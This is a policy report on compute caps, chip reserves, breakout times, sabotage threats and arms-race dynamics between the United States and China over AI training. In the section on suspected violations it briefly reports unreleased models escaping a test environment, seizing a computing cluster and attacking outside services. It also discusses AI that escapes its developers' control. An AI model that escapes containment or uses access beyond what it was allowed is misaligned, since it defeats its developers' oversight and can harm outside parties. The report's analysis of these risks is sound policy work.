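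The fastest plan for a gigawatt data center, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, allows 12 months for construction. A party that stored its chips in a warehouse without a data center ready for them would therefore be slow to use its reserve. Large data centers are hard to hide because of their physical size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

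**Stored weights.** As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A party could keep the weights of its best model and resume training from them, which might save much of the work of a new run. Two parties with equal numbers of chips could therefore have very different breakout times if one had better weights. Inspectors could seal a declared copy, but they could not rule out a second copy hidden on a drive.

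**Training methods.** A single discovery can substitute for a large number of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. The draft would ban research into better general-purpose training methods and let inspectors see the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, where they might notice an unfamiliar technique. But if a small team found an improvement and saved it for a breakout, inspectors would have no physical stock to count.

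**Staff.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are essential. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The draft would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they worked. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

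A reserve needs those people to stay in practice, which is easier for AI than for nuclear weapons because a cap would permit smaller training runs all the time. A run just under the cap would exercise most of the same skills, but it might take 10,000 chips only two or three days, so the engineers would get little experience of keeping 100,000 chips working together for months.

**Chip factories.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. Inspectors could therefore watch most of the industry at a few sites. But the United States and China could not each rely on a share of this industry as a reserve, because many of the factories are in Taiwan and might stop working in the same crisis that made either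 country want more chips. China's chip industry is growing and could gradually give it a more secure supply.

### How long a training run takes

The time for a training run is the total computation divided by the useful speed of the chips:

T = F / (N × S × U)

Here F is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of chips, S is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the run uses. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting, and a well-managed run might use half of that.

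The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the draft's cap. A hundred thousand chips would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. The next table gives the times for other numbers of chips. Its last column assumes that better methods have made the same result possible with a tenth of the computation.

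| Chips | Reaching the cap, 10²⁴ FLOP | A run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same result after a tenfold gain in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years | 200 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach the cap in two years instead of four, because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chip does about twice as fast. Either way, nobody could secretly train a frontier model on one unmonitored group of chips. A country could try to split 100,000 chips into 6,250 groups of 16 and link them over ordinary connections. To make this harder, the draft forbids such linking and bans research on training methods that would work across scattered sites.

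The second column shows that the cap itself provides little warning. A party with 100,000 chips could exceed it within a single working day, but would need almost four more months to match Grok 4. As with Iran's centrifuges, the breakout time depends on which capability counts as breakout, and here the two times differ by a factor of 500.

These times cover only the main training run, on chips that are already connected. A party returning to large-scale training after a long pause would first have to reconnect its chips, prepare data, run smaller experiments and fix the faults that appear when many chips work together. After the main run, it would have to train the model further to follow instructions and use tools. Adding chips would not shorten all of this work, so a party with a million chips would probably need much longer than 12 days.

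The runs could also get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of such growth, the largest run would take 100,000 chips about 19 months and a million chips about two months. If a cap stopped that growth, the parties would have to decide whether their reserves should be able to produce models that match the last ones before the cap or go well beyond them.

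### What better methods do to the cap

Methods that are ten times as efficient help a party as much as having ten times as many chips. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use, developers would reach that efficiency in about two years. If only one party had these methods, its reserve of 100,000 chips would be as fast as a rival's million, but inspectors who counted only chips would report that the rival was far ahead.

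If research continued freely, better methods would also let developers train a model as capable as Grok 4 within the cap. This would take less than six years if efficiency tripled each year, and about 18 months if it rose 60-fold each year, the highest rate that Barnett cites.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the limit as methods improve. A panel of experts would give new models a broad set of tests. If a model reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model, the panel could lower the limit accordingly. The proposal includes a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

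If the parties had a reserve, they would also have to change its size each time the limit changed. Suppose they had agreed that each should need about four months to train a model as capable as Grok 4. If better methods then cut the computation needed by a factor of ten, each party's 100,000 chips could train such a model in 12 days, and each would have to cut its reserve to 10,000 chips to restore the four-month interval. Each would want proof that the others had given up their other 90,000 chips.

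### How many chips there are, and where

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and the equivalent of about 16 million was probably in operation, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used the equivalent of fewer than 4 million, so most of the world's AI computing power was outside the companies best known for training frontier models.

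The United States has much more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent, measured by the electricity the chips use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports a similar figure. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s, or some 12 percent of the chips in operation.

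If the American share of operating chips is also about three-quarters, the United States has around 12 million. If each country could quickly turn a tenth of its chips over to one training run the size of Grok 4's, the United States would finish in about 10 days and China in about 58. These figures are idealized because they ignore the difficulty of bringing that many chips together, but China would still take about six times as long if both countries faced the same difficulties.

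The gap at individual sites may be larger. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Large single sites matter because chips can exchange data more easily within a building than between cities. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in late 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

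The parties could try to deal with the imbalance by setting aside equal reserves, for example 100,000 chips each, as Tier One in Ford's terms. But if the other chips, Tier Two, went on running existing models, the United States would have almost 12 million of them and China almost 2 million. If the United States broke out by diverting only 5 percent of its Tier Two chips, it would add about 600,000, six times its official reserve. China would add about 95,000 by diverting the same share. Equal reserves would therefore do little to correct the imbalance unless inspectors could keep all the Tier Two chips from being used for training.

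Chip counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference of about 1.3 million chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine days. Trade records show why the range is so wide. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Inspectors with access to data centers could count more accurately than analysts working from such records, though owners would be least willing to declare smuggled chips.

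Private companies own most of what a government would need for an AI reserve. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An American president would need contracts or emergency powers to use their chips, which could delay a response.

### Why later steps may go faster

Enriching half the uranium needed for a bomb does not make a state's centrifuges work any faster on the rest. An AI developer, however, can use its latest model to write code, plan experiments and improve training data for the next one. It might therefore cover the second half of the distance to a dangerous model much faster than the first.

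Suppose four equally difficult steps separate an early model from a dangerous one, and researchers would need 12 months for each step without help from AI. If progress were like enrichment, all four steps would take 48 months, and a cap that allowed the first two would leave a breakout time of 24 months. Suppose instead that each completed step doubles the researchers' speed. The steps then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so a cap set after the second step leaves 4.5 months, and one set after the third leaves 1.5.

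The doubling is hypothetical, and the real effect could be much smaller, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and faster programming does little to relieve a shortage of chips. But even if AI speeds up research only modestly, raising the cap slightly could remove a lot of warning time, and two parties with the same chips would have unequal reserves if one had a better model to help its researchers.

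Inspectors would find it hard to prevent this help. Scher and colleagues note that checking whether chips are training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing model is working on. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their help to matter much. Developers have since come to rely more on their models for AI research, so a cap that left today's best models running would permit a more powerful research tool than the models they were assessing.

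Negotiators could choose a breakout time first and derive the cap from it, as the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal did. One advocate of an AI pause has suggested aiming for two to three years, so that even if the estimate proved badly wrong, governments would probably still have about a year to react. The parties could reach the target by limiting chips, the models that researchers may use, or both. If the permitted models were weaker, the parties might be able to allow more chips. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority in charge would have to tighten one limit or the other.

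With today's models, that target might require developers to destroy the weights of their most capable systems. If nobody kept a copy, this would push back everyone's starting point, including a cheater's, but no further than the best model whose weights were already public, because nobody could recall those copies.

A reserve that can resume training in two weeks is incompatible with a two-year breakout time unless something delays its use. The consultants of 1946 wanted a similar delay after the seizure of a nuclear plant. The parties could delay the use of an AI reserve by storing the chips unpowered, keeping the networking equipment elsewhere, and leaving part of the electrical supply unfinished. The reserve would then resemble a stock of weapon parts that takes months to assemble.

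### Who could unlock the chips

Locks built into the chips could also create a delay. Al Ramiah and colleagues include several such controls in their "compute pause button", a set of measures for stopping large training runs. A chip might stop working after a certain number of operations, need a license to continue, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. A registry would track the chips from the factory onward, and quotas would limit production.

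Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of these controls from earlier proposals by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The controls are meant to enforce a pause, so a reserve would need an agreed way to release them. If every unlocking required the approval of both the United States and China, a country that cheated could keep the other's reserve locked by refusing. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which each country could permanently disable the other's chips. But the locks would not slow a breakout if each country could unlock its own chips whenever it liked.

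A third possibility is a lock that opens a fixed time after its owner publicly requests it. Rivals would learn of the request at once but could not veto it. A 90-day delay would give them time to negotiate while their own locks counted down. This would resemble O'Hanlon's rules for rebuilding nuclear weapons, under which a threatened government had to explain itself to others but made the final decision.

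The lock would have to withstand engineers employed by the country that owned the chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to use against a capable government, provided that government would face serious consequences if caught tampering. Less secure versions might be ready within months. They think engineers could add the controls to existing chips in another one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, a delay would depend on inspectors guarding disconnected equipment, and it would last only as long as the owner needed to remove the inspectors and reconnect it.

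## Whether an AI reserve would deter cheating on a compute cap

A government that secretly trained a model above a compute cap would have to finish it and benefit from it before its rivals resumed training and caught up. The formula for the window of advantage, W = D + L + R − C, roughly estimates how long it would have. D and L are again the times its rivals need to notice and to decide, while C and R are now the times the government and its rivals, respectively, need to produce the model.

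### Early and late detection

Suppose two countries each have a reserve of 100,000 chips, and one of them cheats by starting work on a model the size of Grok 4. The main training run takes about 120 days. If reconnecting the chips and running small experiments takes 60 days beforehand, and training the model to follow instructions and use tools takes 60 days afterwards, either country needs 240 days in total. Suppose also that the rival takes 30 days to decide on a response and, except in the third row of the table, cannot copy the cheater's work.

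| Case | Rival starts | Cheater finishes | Rival finishes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors notice on day 30 | Day 60 | Day 240 | Day 300 | 60 days |
| Nobody notices until the model is in use on day 240 | Day 270 | Day 240 | Day 510 | 270 days |
| The same, but the rival obtains a copy 30 days later | Needs no training run | Day 240 | Day 270 | 30 days |
| A party withdraws openly after 120 days' notice | Day 120 | Day 360 | Day 360 | None |

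The last row uses the four-month notice period recommended in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The rival decides during the notice period, so both countries start training on the same day. Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that the paper cites.

With early detection, the rival learns of the breach 210 days before it faces the finished model. It can use that time to demand inspections, impose sanctions or bargain while its own chips are at work. With late detection, it has only the reserve, which still leaves it behind for nine months. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a similar point about inspections in *Proving the Negative* (2026), writing that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

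These windows would shrink if the parties kept adding chips. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After a two-year pause in which everyone's computing power doubles every six months, the same country needs only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to respond to a secret advance, so deterring one takes more monitoring. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

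In Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal reserves would remove the advantage of a country with a faster reserve, but they would also make the parties' computing power more alike, which would require much better inspections.

### When resuming training repeats the harm

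Governments might want a compute cap because they fear that one of them would get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others. In that case, the threat to resume training works much as Schell hoped the threat to rebuild bombs would. Or governments might fear, as Scher and colleagues do, that training could produce an AI nobody can control. A government that responded to a breach by resuming training would then also risk producing such an AI.

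Rebuilding bombs is dangerous too, but a government can leave a rebuilt bomb in a bunker for decades. An AI system might escape its developers' control while they are still testing it. Gan separates the danger of having a capable model in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties are not yet known, and assumes that each makes up half the total. A government that resumed training would increase both dangers.

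A simple comparison, made for this report, shows when the threat is believable. Suppose one large project has a chance q of ending in a catastrophe for everyone, and a second project independently runs the same risk. The chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is then 2q − q². If q is 10 percent, the second project raises the total risk from 10 to 19 percent.

Let q be the chance that one state's training causes a catastrophe, independently of the other's, and let d be the harm of living under the cheater's domination as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe. If the rival does nothing, its expected loss is q + (1 − q)d. If it resumes training to restore the balance, its expected loss is 2q − q². Resuming is better only if d is greater than q. A government that thinks domination would be 30 percent as bad as catastrophe should resume training if q is 10 percent, but not if q is 50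 percent. The threat to resume training therefore becomes less credible as the danger that justified the cap increases. The cheater has reason to doubt the threat, because it knows that its rival signed the agreement out of fear of training.

Gan's model assumes that a government which discovers cheating in time will think resuming development is worth the extra risk. But the main scenario uses a borrowed estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. By the comparison above, resuming would then be worth the risk only if domination were at least three-quarters as bad as catastrophe, which some governments might think it is.

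*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a reason to expect a government to resume anyway. A catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser of a race alike, so each government faces that risk whether it races or waits. The risk therefore cancels out of the decision, leaving only the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which governments go ahead even though they expect to lose by it, and restrains no one.

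This result holds only if a government faces the same danger whatever it does. If its own project adds a separate risk, only the risk from the cheater's project cancels out. Tan's argument also counts both for and against a reserve, since governments that would resume training regardless of the danger might also break the cap regardless of it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion with an earlier model, which Tan discusses. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if a misaligned AI would harm each side more than going first would benefit it. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because they studied countries deciding whether to start a race and Tan studied countries already in one. Countries that are all obeying a cap resemble those deciding whether to race, but once a breach is discovered they are more like countries already racing. Fear of misaligned AI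 might therefore keep governments from breaking the cap but fail to stop them from racing once one of them had broken it.

Defenders of a reserve can reply that a government could carry out the threat in stages. On day 60 of the early case, the rival could start preparing its chips and offer to stop if the cheater stopped. For months the rival's work would be no more dangerous than the training developers did before the cap. In Gan's main scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month period of full-speed development. So the rival could show it was serious well before it added much to the risk, and a cheater that expected this might decide not to cheat.

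I find no equally good reply for late detection.

By then the cheater already has its model and cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, so it has little to offer in exchange for the rival's restraint. The rival would have to train all the way to the dangerous level or accept being behind.

### What a lead in AI is worth

A 60-day lead might be worth very little, or it might keep growing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja take the second possibility seriously in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They expect AI systems to eventually do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

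Suppose, for illustration, that each new model cuts the time needed for the next one by a quarter. The cheater finishes its first model on day 240, its second on day 420 and its third on day 555. With late detection, its rival follows the same path 270 days behind. By the time the rival has one model, the cheater has two. The cheater has four when the rival has two, and six when the rival has three. With early detection, the rival is only 60 days behind and finishes each of its first four models before the cheater finishes the next one.

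A cheater would still have to turn better models into power. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that undermined nuclear deterrence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects arguments on both sides. It notes that countries can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every warhead might leave dozens working. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that human-level AI would not automatically bring dominance. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail.

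Hacking is one way a cheater might gain an advantage within a short window. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model, but a cheater could keep such flaws secret and exploit them. Its rivals could look for the same flaws by running existing models on their reserve chips. This would involve no dangerous training, though weaker models would probably miss some flaws.

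Recent experience suggests that leads in AI do not last long. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to about 2–3 months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years, but adds that most technical advances in one country soon reach the other. If Asia Society is right, a cheater caught early would gain about the same lead that the best American developers already have over their Chinese rivals, which has not let the United States dominate China.

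Theft could shorten a lead further. Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (2025) that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that security at the leading American developers was far too weak to withstand a determined foreign government. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's 2025 article in TIME, described similar warnings about data centers. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal human-level AI if China develops it first.

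Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell access to their models. Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. It could not have done so if those models had been secret. A government that broke a cap in secret would presumably guard its work more closely, so its lead might last longer than a company's.

A country that stole the cheater's model weights would also need chips to run them. Delaney points out that China might not be able to compete with the United States even if it had the same models, because it has less computing power. A reserve would help, since a country with stolen weights could use it to run many copies at once and would not have to repeat the dangerous training. This may be a better use for a reserve than the one its name suggests, but parties could hardly write espionage into a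 treaty as the remedy for a breach.

Gan finds that a pause between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of about seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. The 60-day window is much shorter than that, and the 270-day window is longer.

### Penalties that involve no training

Governments could respond to a breach without training an AI system of their own. Scher and colleagues rely on enforcement against open violations, which they compare with past interventions to stop countries from breaking arms control agreements. Daley suggests milder steps first, such as more intrusive inspections or suspending the violator's access to the other party's markets. Both approaches avoid the extra danger of a second AI project, but they are hard to use against a great power, for the reasons that troubled the planners of nuclear abolition.

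Tan would instead reduce the gain from coming first. If countries agreed in advance to share the benefits of advanced AI, coming second would be less of a disaster, so they would have less reason to go first. Tan thinks this could help when inspections are least stable, just before a country might break out. But a country that had won a decisive lead would have little reason to keep its promise to share.

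The most widely discussed alternative is sabotage. In 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, first with spying and covert sabotage, then with cyberattacks, and finally perhaps by bombing data centers. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on warnings, limits and inspections.

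The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a country acts before its rival's project succeeds. In the window model, sabotage increases C, the time the cheater needs. If a rival with a reserve detected the breach on day 30, it would have to delay the cheater by only 60 days to close the window. A 60-day delay would achieve little for a rival without a reserve.

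### Objections to sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney mainly complain that nobody knows which act would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a developer could always take one more small step. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this is the last possible moment to react. It also argues that the case for inspections is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspectors, but without inspectors a country may not know when to carry out the threat.

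Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by shutting down the American power grid. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A compute cap would provide a clearer line. MIRI recommends a similar approach, in which the threat applies to chip production and large concentrations of chips.

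Second, the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter cheating. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having someone else wreck it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a country that could not be stopped would have to spend money on protection, which would reveal its intentions. A reserve gives a cheater more to lose, because if it provokes its rival into resuming training, it ends up facing a capable AI that would not have existed if it had complied.

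Countries might also be afraid to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Bombing American data centers would be even more dangerous. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 percent. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

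### How much sabotage would delay a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers save their progress as they train, so they can return to an earlier version after an attack. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of sabotage by software, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and neither ever stopped the other's.

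Physical attacks would destroy more, but a fast-growing industry could soon replace the losses. If a country's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's example, it gains as many chips in the next six months as it already has. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of its chips would set it back by less than six months, provided that new chips kept arriving. The government could also give all the surviving chips to its leading project. If that project had been using a tenth of the country's chips before the attack, it would have as many as before.

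An attacker could do more lasting damage by destroying the chip factories, which are few and slow to rebuild. But the effect would be smaller once a country had all the chips it needed, and many of the factories are in Taiwan, where an attack could start a much larger war. A saboteur would have better prospects under a compute cap. If the parties had also agreed to limit chip production, as Scher and colleagues propose, a cheater would need much longer to replace what it lost.

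The threat of sabotage would be difficult to combine with a reserve, however. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, and advise countries not to protect them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but a reserve has to survive an attack. A country that put its 100,000 reserve chips in hardened sites could use the same sites to protect a secret training run from sabotage. The parties would have to decide whether to rely more on the threat of sabotage or on the reserve.

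### Warning each other instead of stopping

Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would keep developing AI, but each would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. In the window model, the agreement would cut D, and R would be short because neither side would have stopped training.

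The bargain makes sense if neither country thinks a small lead would last, and if each would lose more by being surprised than it would gain from secrecy. Daley concludes that if a lead might become permanent, the country in front would have no reason to take part. Mutual warning also doesn't address the second reason for a cap, because two governments could tell each other about every dangerous project and still run them all.

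Even this much monitoring could be hard to agree on. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily its owner uses them. They would also learn how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. Daley fears a vicious circle in which governments restrict access to protect their secrets, critics, still uncertain, demand stricter inspections, and those inspections threaten more secrets. He wants monitoring systems that reveal whether a party has complied and as little else as possible, but says nobody yet knows whether they would work against a hostile government. A reserve would need such systems too, because of the conflict Mazarr saw between verification and survivability.

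### The case against counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and setting a ceiling, and that AI is not a kind of weapon. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins without any change that an inspector could see. They do not think inspectors could limit any of the things that matter, which are computing time, weights, engineers and electricity. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.

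Their example concerns the use of a finished model, whereas a compute cap limits the training of new ones. Daley thinks large training runs are visible enough to monitor for now, but agrees that the measure will not work forever. Some newer models gain abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a limit on training would not cover. If a party could activate the reserve only after a forbidden training run, it could not use the reserve to respond to these gains either.

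Dodge and Hochberg also rely on counting chips more than they admit. They want strict export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and officials can enforce those controls only if they can keep track of chips. They cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men in 2025 with lying about where servers containing restricted chips were going. If smuggling makes a treaty impossible to verify, it also weakens the export controls they prefer.

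Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and the Chinese government to ignore it whenever that was useful. Like David Kay, they cite Germany's unpunished violations of the Treaty of Versailles. A reserve is partly a response to this problem, since a country could resume training without waiting for others to agree. But its government would still have to decide to do so, and the governments that overlooked German rearmament had also been free to rearm.

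A balanced reserve would also require the United States to give up the advantage that Dodge and Hochberg most want to keep. They cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs to AI will lose half its value in five to ten years, and think good policy could push that toward ten. An American government that agreed with them would see little reason to let China have as many reserve chips as the United States.

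## Whether an AI reserve would start a race to resume training

Most warnings that a rival has broken a compute cap would be ambiguous. A government that waited for proof might fall weeks behind a rival that had already begun training. Critics of nuclear reserves expected the fear of falling behind to push even peaceful governments into rearming. Governments could put a reserve of AI chips to work sooner than most weapons plants, though losing a race to resume training would probably be less dangerous at first than losing a race to rearm.

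### From a suspected violation to a race

Suppose two countries have obeyed a cap for a year. Each has a reserve of 100,000 chips, which run existing models for customers in the meantime. During a dispute over Taiwan, inspectors notice that the chips at one country's data center are exchanging far more data than running finished models requires. The owner blames faulty software, and may be right. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. An inspector who saw only the activity on such a cluster might mistake it for a secret government project.

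The other government can prepare without breaking the cap by recalling engineers, collecting data and rehearsing with training runs just below the limit. It would take the same steps if it were planning a breakout, so the first government, which may have done nothing wrong, now sees warning signs too. If the first government also prepares, each can use the other's preparations to justify its own. In the stag hunt from the rearmament game, a government that would prefer nobody to train should still start training if it thinks the chance that its rival will refrain is below two-thirds. Fear that the rival will sabotage its data centers gives it another reason to hurry.

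Once two countries have resumed training, safety testing is the easiest step to cut. Suppose one country will finish its model 30 days before the other, and each had planned 90 days of tests before using its model. If the follower does all its tests, the leader can do all of its own and still be first. If the leader thinks the follower will skip them, it has to test for fewer than 30 days to stay first. The follower, expecting the leader to hurry, has more reason to skip its own tests. A rule requiring both to test for 90 days, with inspectors at both sites, would keep the leader 30 days ahead and let both finish testing.

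Governments could also find it hard to undo a race they had agreed to stop. Suppose they halt on day 120 of a 240-day effort. Inspectors can watch engineers disconnect the chips, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy of the half-trained model. The next race might therefore take only about 120 days. In the nuclear case, inspectors could at least take half-assembled warheads apart.

### How this race would differ from rearmament

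The main training run for a frontier model can be shorter than the figures for Grok 4 suggest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A hundred thousand H100 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, while a run the size of Grok 4's would take them 116 days. McCandlish's figure covers a single run and excludes the experiments before it.

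Mazarr's stored warhead parts, the fastest of the nuclear schemes, would have been about as quick to use as an AI reserve. Any country with a large stock of working AI chips has such a reserve, whether or not it planned one. The chips can also serve customers until they are needed for training. Satellites would have more trouble detecting that switch than the restart of a disused weapons plant, which may produce visible truck traffic and steam, because the chips stay in the same building and use the same power lines.

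A nuclear reserve tends to become slower to use if it is neglected, as the Fogbank episode showed, but an AI reserve may become faster even with the same chips, because training methods improve. Each government would have to guess how far its rival's methods had come, and in a crisis it would probably guess high.

Other differences make a race less likely. A country that rebuilt nuclear weapons first could bomb its rival's plants within hours. A country with a new AI model would still have to turn it into military or economic power, and under a compute cap its rival would keep its army and any nuclear weapons it had. Coming second would therefore be less disastrous unless the lead kept growing, and in the rearmament game, a government with less to lose from coming second is more willing to hold.

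The number of data centers also helps, because a few bombs could cripple the American warhead system but could not destroy millions of chips spread across many sites. The largest sites would still be tempting targets.

Dependence on a few chip makers limits how far a race could escalate. Neither side could quickly enlarge its reserve if inspectors were watching the factories, so both would have to race mostly with the chips they already had. But a country that expected a war to cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips might want to start training while its existing chips were still new.

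### Why equal chips would not give equal speed

By Epoch AI's estimates, a tenth of each country's AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s in the United States and 200,000 in China. With those chips, China would finish 48 days after the United States on a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only 10 days after on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. As the necessary runs get smaller, the American advantage in chips matters less compared with the work before and after the run.

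Better methods can make up for a shortage of electricity as well as chips. A country with power for only half of its 100,000 chips would train as fast as a rival running 500,000 if its methods were ten times as efficient as the rival's.

The countries would also start from different models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has shown results for three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If a cap had taken effect that month, inspectors who looked only at public models would have underestimated how capable a model Anthropic could resume training from.

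The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese developers. In cybersecurity, they match the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. This comparison excludes models that Chinese companies haven't released, so it is only a rough guide to how far behind China would be at the start of a race.

### AI help with the research

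Existing models could shorten a restart by helping researchers prepare it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on this. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

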